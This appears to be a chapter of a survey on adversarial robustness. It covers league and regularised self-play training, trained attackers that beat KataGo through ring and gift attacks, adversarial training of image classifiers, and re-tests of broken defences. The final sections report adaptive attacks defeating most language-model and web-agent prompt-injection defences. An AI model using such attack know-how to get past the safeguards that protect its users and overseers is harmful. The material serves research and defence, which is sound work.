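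Vinyals and colleagues tested the rules for choosing opponents in shorter runs, with one race on one map and no exploiters. They measured strength by Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents, and forgetting by the learner's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over the run.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Half latest self, half prioritised | 1540 | 71% |
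| Latest self only | 1519 | 46% |
| Prioritised only | 1273 | about 70% |
| Uniform only | 1143 | about 70% |

The mixture was only 21 rating points stronger than plain self-play, so by the paper's rating formula it would win about 52% of games between them. But plain self-play did far worse against its own past versions. Training only on uniformly sampled past versions preserved old skills but produced a much weaker player, which the mixture would beat about 84% of the time by the same formula.

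Vinyals and colleagues treat the 46% win rate as a sign of forgetting, though cycling would also lower it. The learner trained on the mixture won at least 71% of its games against each of its past versions, so such losses seem avoidable despite the cycles in StarCraft.

Exploiters made a larger difference. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. The whole league's score when its best mixture of agents played a rival population's best mixture rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. These figures probably favour the full league somewhat, because its agents had trained against league exploiters and the test agents included 20 league exploiters, along with 20 main agents from a full league run.

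Human data mattered more to AlphaStar's performance than any choice of opponents. A version trained without human data reached an Elo of only 149. This fits the spinning-top argument for starting from imitation, though human games also helped AlphaStar find long sequences of actions that random exploration would almost never produce.

In the full run, the main agents improved steadily, including against held-out agents trained to follow 17 particular strategies. The main exploiters did worse over time, which suggests that the main agents became harder to exploit. The equilibrium among all saved players gave most of its weight to recent ones, so old strategies did not return.

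The table of results contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles with at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone, counting only cycles in which each player had a win rate of at least 70% against the next. The gap is too large to be explained by the greater number of trios that include an exploiter. About 900 players form 121 million trios, and about 2.5% of those were cycles. Even if only 90 of the players were main agents, they would form over 117,000 trios, and 200 cycles would be less than 0.2% of those. We would expect few cycles among main agents because each new version trained to beat the old ones.

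### What a high ranking leaves out

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on the game's public server under anonymous accounts. The final version ranked above 99.8% of rated players, while the network trained only by imitation ranked above 84%. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this test does not directly measure how easily opponents could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly.

A ranking averages a program's results over the opponents it happens to face, so a program can rank highly despite a serious weakness. Suppose a program always loses to one strategy and beats all others, and one opponent in a thousand uses that strategy. DeepMind tested the final AlphaStar in 90 games, 30 for each race. Over 90 games, the program in this example would have about a 91% chance of never facing the strategy that beats it.

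### Why AlphaZero did without a league

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go only by self-play, without human games. One reason this worked is that the players can see the whole board. In such games, the best move depends only on the position, and a player can play perfectly without choosing moves at random.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that hidden information changes this. The value of a decision then also depends on what the player would have done if their hidden information had been different. In poker, for example, a large bet works as a bluff only if the player also makes large bets with strong hands. How often to bet large with weak hands and with strong ones depend on each other and on how often the opponent calls, and this kind of problem makes learners circle.

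AlphaZero also searched ahead before each move and trained its network to match the results of the search. The search could include replies that the network would rarely play on its own, so AlphaZero was less likely to miss a simple counter-strategy.

Self-play also keeps opponents well matched. In Elo's model, a small gain in skill changes the probability of winning about 25 times more between equal players than when one side wins 99% of the time.

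None of this guarantees a sound player. A game with a perfect strategy can still have cycles among imperfect ones, and the signalling theorem shows that Go contains enormous cycles. Newly trained attackers later found serious weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program trained in much the same way.

### Regularisation instead of a league

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, so there are more than 10³³ possible starting arrangements. DeepMind trained DeepNash (2022) to play Stratego through self-play rather than against a league of opponents. It used the method of Perolat and colleagues, which reduces cycling by penalising departures from a reference strategy.

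DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on a Stratego website. Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program, argue that this record overstates its strength, because few top players still used the site and the opponents didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. Sokota and colleagues estimate that a similar training run would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, based on what one of DeepNash's developers remembered about its training.

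A simpler method of the same kind, magnetic mirror descent, was introduced by Sokota and others in 2023. At each step, the learner chooses the strategy π that maximises

Σₐ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

where q(a) is the value of action a and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term rewards good actions. The second pulls the strategy towards a fixed reference ρ, usually close to random play. The third keeps it near the current strategy πₜ, and a larger η allows bigger steps.

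Whether the learner settles depends on the balance between the strength of the pull, α, and the step size, η. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a learner starts near the equilibrium and plays a copy of itself, with an equal mixture as the reference. With α = 0.05, it spirals inward if η is below about 0.30 and outward if η is larger. When α is small, the limit on η is about six times α, so a learner that gradually weakens the pull also has to take smaller steps. The pull has to weaken because in most games it shifts the equilibrium, as it does in DeepNash's method.

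### Comparisons that measure exploitability

Standard reinforcement learning methods already contain similar terms. PPO, one of the most widely used, limits the size of each update and usually includes a bonus for entropy, or randomness. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) therefore suspected that earlier studies had dismissed plain self-play because they hadn't tuned it properly.

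They wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five games: Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see the opponent's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million situations that players can tell apart, compared with 936 in Leduc poker, the usual test.

Rudolph and colleagues compared three simple self-play methods (PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) with four more specialised ones: Neural Fictitious Self-Play, PSRO, DeepNash's method, and ESCHER, which is based on minimising regret. They tried 50 settings of each method in each game, then ran the best five again with ten new random seeds. Each of the 7,000 runs lasted 10 million steps.

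None of the specialised methods outperformed the simple ones. DeepNash's method and Neural Fictitious Self-Play matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did badly in most of the games. In the four tic-tac-toe and Hex games, its median setting ended with an exploitability of 0.99 or 1, where 1 means a best response wins every game, and only a tenth of its settings got below about 0.7 to 0.8. Magnetic mirror descent reached about 0.14 and 0.20 in two of those games, though these are estimates from approximate best responses.

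Some PSRO runs found an exact equilibrium in one Hex game. The first player in that game has a winning strategy that needs no randomness, so the solution can consist of a single agent.

PSRO's main problem may be that each round requires a new best response. With a fixed budget, the developer has to choose between many poor responses and a few good ones. When Rudolph and colleagues trained each response for longer, the results got worse. Fictitious play was slow even without neural networks. After 512 rounds in one of the tic-tac-toe games, its exploitability was still 0.29, while a regret-minimising method had reached 0.0004.

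The comparison also suggests that simple self-play had a poor reputation because of low default settings for the entropy bonus. Simple self-play worked best on average with a bonus between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in popular software libraries were between 0 and 0.01.

These results don't rule out population methods in general. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the original versions of PSRO and Neural Fictitious Self-Play, that four of their five games are similar, and that longer training might change the ranking. Sokota also co-wrote the paper, so the team had a stake in the simple methods, although it published its code and every run.

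The results from AlphaStar's league and the xiangqi program JiangJun also favour training against populations of opponents. Comparing a league with a carefully tuned regularised learner, both trained in StarCraft with the same budget, would be more informative than any of these results.

### Simple self-play at a larger scale

Sokota and colleagues used regularised self-play to build Ataraxos, a Stratego program that cost less than $8,000 to train and played about 160 million games, compared with DeepNash's 5.5 billion. Early in training, the program's updates were large and the regularisation pulled it strongly towards random play. The team reduced both over time. When they reduced the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then lost its randomness, learned little more and often became easy to exploit. When they reduced it too slowly, the program remained weak.

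Ataraxos also searches before each move by simulating games between copies of its own network. The search raised its Elo rating from 2095 to 2218, but only with a penalty for departing from the network's usual choices. Without the penalty, the rating fell to 1733, because the search tested moves against only one opponent, its own network, and exploited quirks that other opponents didn't share.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Unlike the people who played AlphaStar and DeepNash online, Niemeijer knew that his opponent was a program that wouldn't adapt to him. He had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned $100 for each win. The match is therefore better evidence of robustness than an online ranking, but it is a much weaker test than training an exploiter, which can play millions of games against a frozen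 copy of the program.

Plain self-play has also worked in the real-time strategy game Generals.io. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. The program ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month trial on the public ladder and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

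They played with a running average of the network's parameters, which was consistently stronger than the latest network. Averaging parameters doesn't reproduce the average strategy that the convergence theorems require, but it can smooth out the noise between similar recent versions. Ataraxos benefited similarly, with less variation between training runs.

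## New attackers against superhuman Go programs

Researchers have trained attackers against frozen copies of finished programs. The first targets were simulated robots. The next was KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, which lost almost every game to its attackers. KataGo's developer and a research team both tried to repair it, but each time newly trained attackers beat the repaired version.

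### Robots that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked the simulated robots that Trapit Bansal and colleagues had trained against random past versions of their opponents. They froze each victim and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. The attacker could observe the victim's actions but not its network, and it trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim.

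In one of the games, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The blocker from Bansal's self-play runs won 47% of the time, while the new attacker won 86%. The attacker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker from the runner by fixing that part of the runner's input at a typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the attacker 99% of the time, but it did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of games. The attacker had therefore been winning by changing what the runner saw. A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the attacker's success.

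Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against the attacker lost its skill against the normal blocker. A runner trained against both mostly kept that skill, though the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. But new attackers, trained in the same way as the first, beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first attacker had beaten the original runner.

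The new attackers had to trip the runner, and Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that the repair protected the runner from attacks that rely only on confusing it. In sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, the method's attackers did worse than normal opponents against two of the three victims, and they did poorly against four-legged robots. All of the victims were below human level, so their weaknesses might have come from a general lack of skill.

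### The ring-group attack

Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns by self-play and searches before each move. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that KataGo is much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits per move.

Their attacker used the same kind of training as KataGo, with three changes:

- It played only against frozen versions of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
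- When its search needed a reply from KataGo, it got one from KataGo's network instead of its own. This requires running a copy of KataGo, but not reading its parameters.
- It started against early versions of KataGo that didn't search, and moved on to stronger ones once it was winning often enough.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and repeated the attack.

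The second attacker found the ring-group attack. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker places a small group where KataGo will surround it, and KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring. The attacker then slowly encloses the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.

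This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 72% against KataGo with 10 million. Training it took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It could also beat other Go programs it hadn't trained against. Human experts learned to win with the same strategy without a computer's help.

The attacker is a poor Go player. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. Wang and colleagues looked for such a cycle because it distinguishes an exploit from better play. A stronger Go program would also beat KataGo but would reveal less about KataGo's flaws. The result also fits poorly with the spinning-top hypothesis, which suggests that programs as strong as KataGo should be in few such cycles.

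Timbers and colleagues, whose miniature poker exploiters appeared earlier, independently obtained a similar result. Wang and colleagues report that their exploiter won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero that used 800 visits.

### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions containing rings. This share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others.

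The repaired KataGo never lost to the original attacker. However, according to the paper's introduction, further training with 8% as much compute as the defence raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%. The detailed results are somewhat less favourable to the attacker. It won 65% of games against the strongest KataGo network of December 2023 at 4,096 visits, and 27% at 65,536. Its total compute, including that used to train the attackers it started from, was 13% of KataGo's.

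The developer then added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues responded by training another attacker, which built larger rings. It won 75% of games against the May version at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 visits.

The larger rings also worked against the December version. The new attacker won 35% of games against it at 65,536 visits, more than the attacker trained specifically to beat it. The December version therefore already had this weakness, and the previous attacker had found a different one.

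A separate attack, called the "gift" attack, used no ring. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. Normally KataGo would then take one stone back, but here that would recreate an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The delay lets the attacker save a group that would otherwise have been captured. The attack won 91% of games against the December version at 512 visits, although 64 visits are enough for that version to play at a superhuman level.

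In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post announcing these results, KataGo's developer explains that the same shape is fairly common in ordinary games, where it is usually harmless. The rule against repetition almost never matters, and the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the rule does. The mistake shows up only two or three moves later, so a longer search usually finds it. The attack's win rate falls sharply above about 1,000 visits.

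Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of both KataGo studies, also tried the new attacks by hand against the December version. He won with the larger ring on his third attempt, with KataGo using 4,096 visits. An earlier ring attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and he managed the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues automated the cycle of attack and defence. They started with the original ring attacker and a 2022 version of KataGo that had never trained on hand-made ring positions. In each round, the defender trained first, playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength. The attacker then trained against the new defender. Each side stayed fixed while the other trained.

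The table shows the computation used for training in each round, in GPU-days (days of work for one Nvidia V100 processor). As the attackers improved, they faced opponents that searched more, and the last column shows the most search each attacker faced.

| Round | Defender's GPU-days | Attacker's GPU-days | Most visits the attacker faced in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
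| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Training all the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training all the defenders. Each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%.

Every attacker used a ring, but the details varied. The second built a very large group inside the ring, the fourth to sixth built a small one at the edge of their own territory, and the ninth built a compact diamond. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can counter every version by capturing the inner group.

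Tseng and colleagues then played every attacker against every defender at several levels of search. Three successive rounds typically looked like this once the defender had at least 16 visits:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | attacker wins | attacker wins | attacker wins |
| Defender 2 | defender wins | attacker wins | attacker wins |
| Defender 3 | defender wins | defender wins | attacker wins |

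Each side could beat all earlier versions of the other. The defenders didn't forget old attacks, probably because their training data still included games from every earlier round. Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned this.

The main exceptions were attackers 5, 6 and 8, which did badly against the defenders they had trained to beat. They more likely got stuck on poor versions of the attack than faced sounder defenders, since attacker 9 beat all of those defenders, even at 4,096 visits. Two of the three also had relatively short training runs. A weak attacker gives the next defender little to learn from, so these rounds may have added less than the others.

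Attacker 9 still won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained two new attackers that had never played the intermediate defenders. One started from an early version of the original attacker that hadn't yet discovered rings. It found its own ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defender's total compute. The other started from the original ring attacker and won 91%. At 4,096 visits, their win rates fell to 4% and 5%.

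### Why this was narrow coverage

With enough search, the defenders neither cycled nor forgot in nine rounds, and they lost only to attackers they hadn't trained against. If they had cycled or forgotten, an old attacker would have started to win again, and "attacker wins" would have reappeared in the lower left of the table above.

Nine rounds could be too few to reveal a long cycle, as the disc game showed. The stronger argument against a cycle is that Go players, unlike rock-paper-scissors players, don't have to give up one defence to gain another. Amateurs can defend against all of these rings with the same simple method, which a program could in principle learn.

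The cycle among amateurs, the attacker, KataGo and professionals doesn't contradict this, because it links different players rather than successive versions of one learner.

KataGo's developer offers an explanation for the narrow coverage in his comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings can vary in a huge number of ways, including their size, how many empty points surround each group, and whether the inner group can survive. Self-play produces few rings, and what the program learns about other large groups doesn't carry over well enough. Once an attacker has found one weakness, training does little to push it towards others, so each attacker probably finds only one or two.

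On this account, the defenders learn to handle only a narrow range of attacks because of mode collapse in the attackers. When nine attackers each settle on one kind of ring, the defender trains against only a small sample of the possible rings, however many games it plays.

Results against other versions of KataGo support this. Attacker 9 won 36% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits, though it had never trained against that version. The December 2023 version had learned from different examples of rings, but the two defences had left some of the same weaknesses.

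### What the defences achieved

The repairs made KataGo harder to attack, particularly when it searched more. The original attacker's strategy quickly carried over from low to high search. Neither of the two new attackers managed this against the final defender, and their progress had slowed or stopped by the end of training. More training might still have worked, since the original attacker also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search. Attacker 9 shows that such strategies still existed against the final defender.

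The compute percentages also understate how much compute the attacks took relative to the repairs. The final defender's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes 21,681 for KataGo's ordinary training and more than 6,000 for the attackers used along the way. The nine repairs took only 282. The new attacker that won 81% of games took about five times as much compute as all nine repairs together. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

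KataGo's own defence also used very few ring positions, so its failure doesn't rule out hand-made examples. But the nine-round defence used attackers in 18% of its games and still failed, so a larger share is probably not enough without more variety. A better test would train on a large share of ring games with thousands of different rings, then evaluate the program on kinds of ring left out of training.

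The nine rounds also made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. The 2022 version that training started from beat the final defender in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits, although the defender was still far stronger than any human. The KataGo results only go up to May 2024, and Tseng and colleagues didn't test the larger networks that the developer had begun releasing that month.

### Whether self-play is to blame

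Ring attacks also work against several other strong Go programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. Like KataGo, these programs probably use AlphaZero-style training and a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail for large rings.

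For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it from scratch by self-play. With enough search it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. After more training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged a ring even on a small 11×11 board, giving White a 79.9% chance of winning although Black had a won position. When the team moved one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right.

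This shows that the weakness doesn't require convolution. A much deeper transformer might still do better, but lack of depth is a less likely explanation because the error occurred on such a small board. More self-play didn't help either. The transformer became vulnerable to ring attacks early in training and showed no sign of becoming less vulnerable as it got stronger.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself always faces an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots. If neither side can attack a ring, neither side loses for building one, and training doesn't correct the program's judgement of rings. The evidence is indirect, since it comes mainly from ruling out convolution. The weakness could also come from the way neural networks generalise, whatever opponents they train against.

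They suggest trying other methods, such as PSRO, which adds trained best responses to a population, or the regularised self-play used to train DeepNash. A fair comparison would use the same network and training compute, change only the choice of opponents, and give new attackers the same budget against each version. If the versions trained with other methods were much harder to exploit, self-play would be the likely cause. If all of them had the same weakness, the network's poor generalisation would be a better explanation. Adding random past versions as opponents probably wouldn't be enough, because Bansal's simulated robots had trained that way and could still be exploited.

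Testing PSRO at this scale would take a lot of compute. The attackers in the nine rounds took an average of 568 GPU-days each, so a hundred best responses would take about 57,000 GPU-days at that rate, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's entire training up to May 2024. Regularised self-play is the more practical place to start because it doesn't need a new best response in every round.

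## Image classifiers and the record of defeated defences

The attackers that beat KataGo each took hundreds of GPU-days to train, which limited how many rounds of attack and repair anyone could run. Attacks on image classifiers need far less computation, so developers can generate a new attack on each training image every time they use it. Outside researchers can also re-test other people's defences in batches, and they have done so several times since 2017. Most of those defences failed, but networks trained on the attacks have resisted attack better and kept improving.

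### Training against the worst small change

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For images, researchers usually let each pixel value change by at most ε (epsilon). Most of the results below come from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. At the usual limit of ε = 8/255, a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, a change people barely notice.

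Without a cap, the task would be impossible. An attacker who could change every value by half the range could turn any picture plain grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They express the developer's aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

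Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change to the image. The loss L is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and E is the average over images. The attacker looks for the change to each image that raises the loss most, and the developer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If the worst-case loss is close to zero for every image, no change within the limit can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses.

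Training alternates between an inner loop for the attacker and an outer loop for the developer:

1. Take a training image and add a random change within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel value would have to move to raise the loss.
3. Move every value a small step in that direction, and trim any change that exceeds ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
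5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered image with its correct label, then go on to the next image.

Steps 1 to 4 are an attack called projected gradient descent. Mądry and colleagues used seven inner steps of 2/255 each on CIFAR-10, so every training update took eight gradient calculations instead of one.

The attacker here has no strategy of its own to adjust and starts again on every image, always against the current network, so the circling that gradient players fall into in the game xy is not the main danger. If the inner loop found the true maximum and the loss were smooth, Danskin's theorem would guarantee that the update in step 5 points in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' runs.

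They also checked how well the inner loop worked. For each of several images, they started the attack from 100,000 random points, and the final losses were all similar. Gradients could still miss a change to the image that produces a much higher loss. The inner loop therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, just as a trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

The resulting network labelled 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 45.8% after an attack of 20 steps. The same design trained on unaltered images labelled 95.2% of unaltered images correctly, so the more robust network was less accurate on ordinary images. Some networks were too small to learn from the strong attack and gave every image the same label, although they could learn from unaltered images.

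### A defence that works only against its training attack

The inner loop needs less computation if it takes a single step of size ε from the original image. This attack, the fast gradient sign method, dates from 2014, and most researchers had given up on using it for training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that it could work, but also that it can fail abruptly. They tested each network with a 50-step attack using ten random starts, at ε = 8/255.

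| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the 50-step attack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

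Wong and colleagues call the collapse to zero catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes an example. At around the 23rd pass through the training images, accuracy under the multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack used in training rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, roughly what such networks score on unmodified images. A developer who tested the network only against the training attack would have wrongly concluded that it had become more robust.

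An example with one pixel shows how this can happen. Suppose that changing the pixel's value by δ raises the loss by δ(8 − δ), and that δ can be at most 8. At δ = 0 the loss slopes upward, so the one-step attack jumps to 8, where the loss is back at its starting value. An attack with steps of 2 reaches 4, where the loss is 16 higher, and stops there because the slope is zero. The network is vulnerable in the middle of the range, but training with the one-step attack never corrects this because it doesn't include those values.

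The measurements fit this explanation. Wong and colleagues found that after a collapse, the multi-step attack tended to choose changes between zero and the limit, instead of near the limit as it does with a robust network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how well the gradient at an image agrees with the gradient at a random nearby point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Agreement fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the effect as gradient masking, in which the network learns weights that make its gradient useless to the attack.

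Researchers disagreed about what triggers the collapse. Wong and colleagues suspected that the training examples vary too little, because a single step from the original image changes nearly every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε, and the network never trains on smaller changes. On this view, the random start helps by including those smaller changes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running a multi-step attack and then pushing every change out to +ε or −ε. Networks trained on these images reached 50.64% under attack, compared with 50.48% for the usual multi-step training, so variety of this kind wasn't necessary. They argue instead that the random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over a short distance. Shortening the step to 7/255 with no randomness gave 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random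 start. The random start also only raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under attack was zero again.

"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" reproduces the sudden loss of robustness seen in one-step adversarial training, using a network with one layer and four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified tiny amounts of noise, and switching it off raised the agreement between gradients from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not find a comparable filter in deep networks. Their remedy penalises disagreement between nearby gradients. It prevented the collapse even at ε = 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with the plain one-step attack.

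The collapse doesn't always happen, and it has occurred with more than one attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't see it with the plain one-step attack on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at limits of 2/255 and 4/255. They saw it with a two-step attack on CIFAR-10 at larger limits. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports it with a different one-step attack and defines it as overfitting to a weak attack rather than to the training images. Researchers are still studying the mechanism. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes the existing explanations as inadequate, and *SORA* (2026) still includes plain one-step training as a baseline for comparing how well other methods avoid the problem.

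Catastrophic overfitting is a clear case of narrow coverage, and it can occur even when the attack is up to date. The one-step attack uses the current network's gradient at every update, so it changes whenever the network does, but it is too weak to find the errors that remain. Running a stronger attack now and then can detect the problem with little compute. Wong and colleagues needed only five attack steps on one small batch of training images to notice the collapse and stop in time.

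### Robustness that doesn't carry over to new images

Training against strong attacks has a problem that develops more slowly. In ordinary deep learning, developers usually train for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images keeps rising or at least levels off. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training this long makes adversarially trained networks less accurate on new images under attack. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on test images under a ten-step attack fell to 43.2% soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, about halfway through the run. It then rose to 51.4% by the end, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. When they continued training some publicly released ImageNet networks, the error rate under attack rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

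Robust overfitting is a slow decline in a classifier's robustness to attack that shows up only on new images. The attack used in training is strong enough to reveal it, whereas catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in robustness, takes a stronger attack to reveal but is visible even on the training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion treat the two as separate problems because their gradient penalty prevented the sudden collapse but not the slow decline.

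The decline had distorted comparisons between training methods, and much of the apparent progress in algorithms had come from a good choice of stopping point. A newer method called TRADES had a published error of 43.4% under attack. Rice and colleagues got 42.3% with the same network design and the same attack by stopping the original method of Mądry and colleagues at its best point. When they ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%.

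Choosing that point using the test images would be a form of cheating, so they also tried choosing it using 1,000 images held back from training. With a smaller network, this gave an error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best point in the run.

None of the standard remedies for overfitting did better than stopping early, except extra data. Penalties on large weights left the final error at 53% or more, and hiding random patches of each training image left it at 48.8%. Larger networks were more robust but still got worse towards the end of training. Adding 500,000 images that another classifier had labelled, and stopping training at the best point, cut the error to 40.2%.

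Rice and colleagues leave the cause open. The result with extra data fits an argument they cite, that robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification does. A network can learn to withstand every small change to the 50,000 training images in ways that don't apply to other images. Training coverage is narrow in this case too, but it lacks variety in images rather than in attacks.

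### Re-tests of published defences

Many published defences use other methods, such as cleaning up the image before classifying it or detecting and rejecting altered images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them with attacks tailored to each one. Five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits. Six did much worse than their developers had believed even against a strong attack that took no account of the detector.

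Two of the ten detectors were extra classifiers trained to recognise altered images. On handwritten digits, they caught at least 98% of altered images when the attacker didn't know about them. An attacker who did know fooled them every time, and had to alter the images only about 10% more than without a detector. On CIFAR-10, one of them caught only 70% of altered images even when the attacker didn't know about it, and it also rejected 40% of normal images.

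In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making gradients uninformative, which catastrophic overfitting also does by accident. The team broke six of those completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two that didn't rely on this effect, withstood the team's attacks. By then researchers knew that defences should be tested against attacks designed to break them, and many papers began to include such tests. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 13 defences, most of which had already been tested this way, and got past all of them.

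Attacks later defeated defences for language models too. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported attack success rates above 90% against most of the 12 defences tested, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report average attack success rates for two kinds of AI agent that operate websites: 91.87% across 10 defence set-ups for one kind and 91.99% across 11 for the other.

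### Why a defence looks stronger to its developers

A real attacker needs only one method that works, but developers often report accuracy against each attack separately. Suppose four attacks each fool a network on an independently chosen random fifth of the images. The network scores 80% against any one of them, but an attacker who tries all four on every image will succeed 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), leaving an accuracy of 41%. Another attack that nobody has thought of yet would lower it further.

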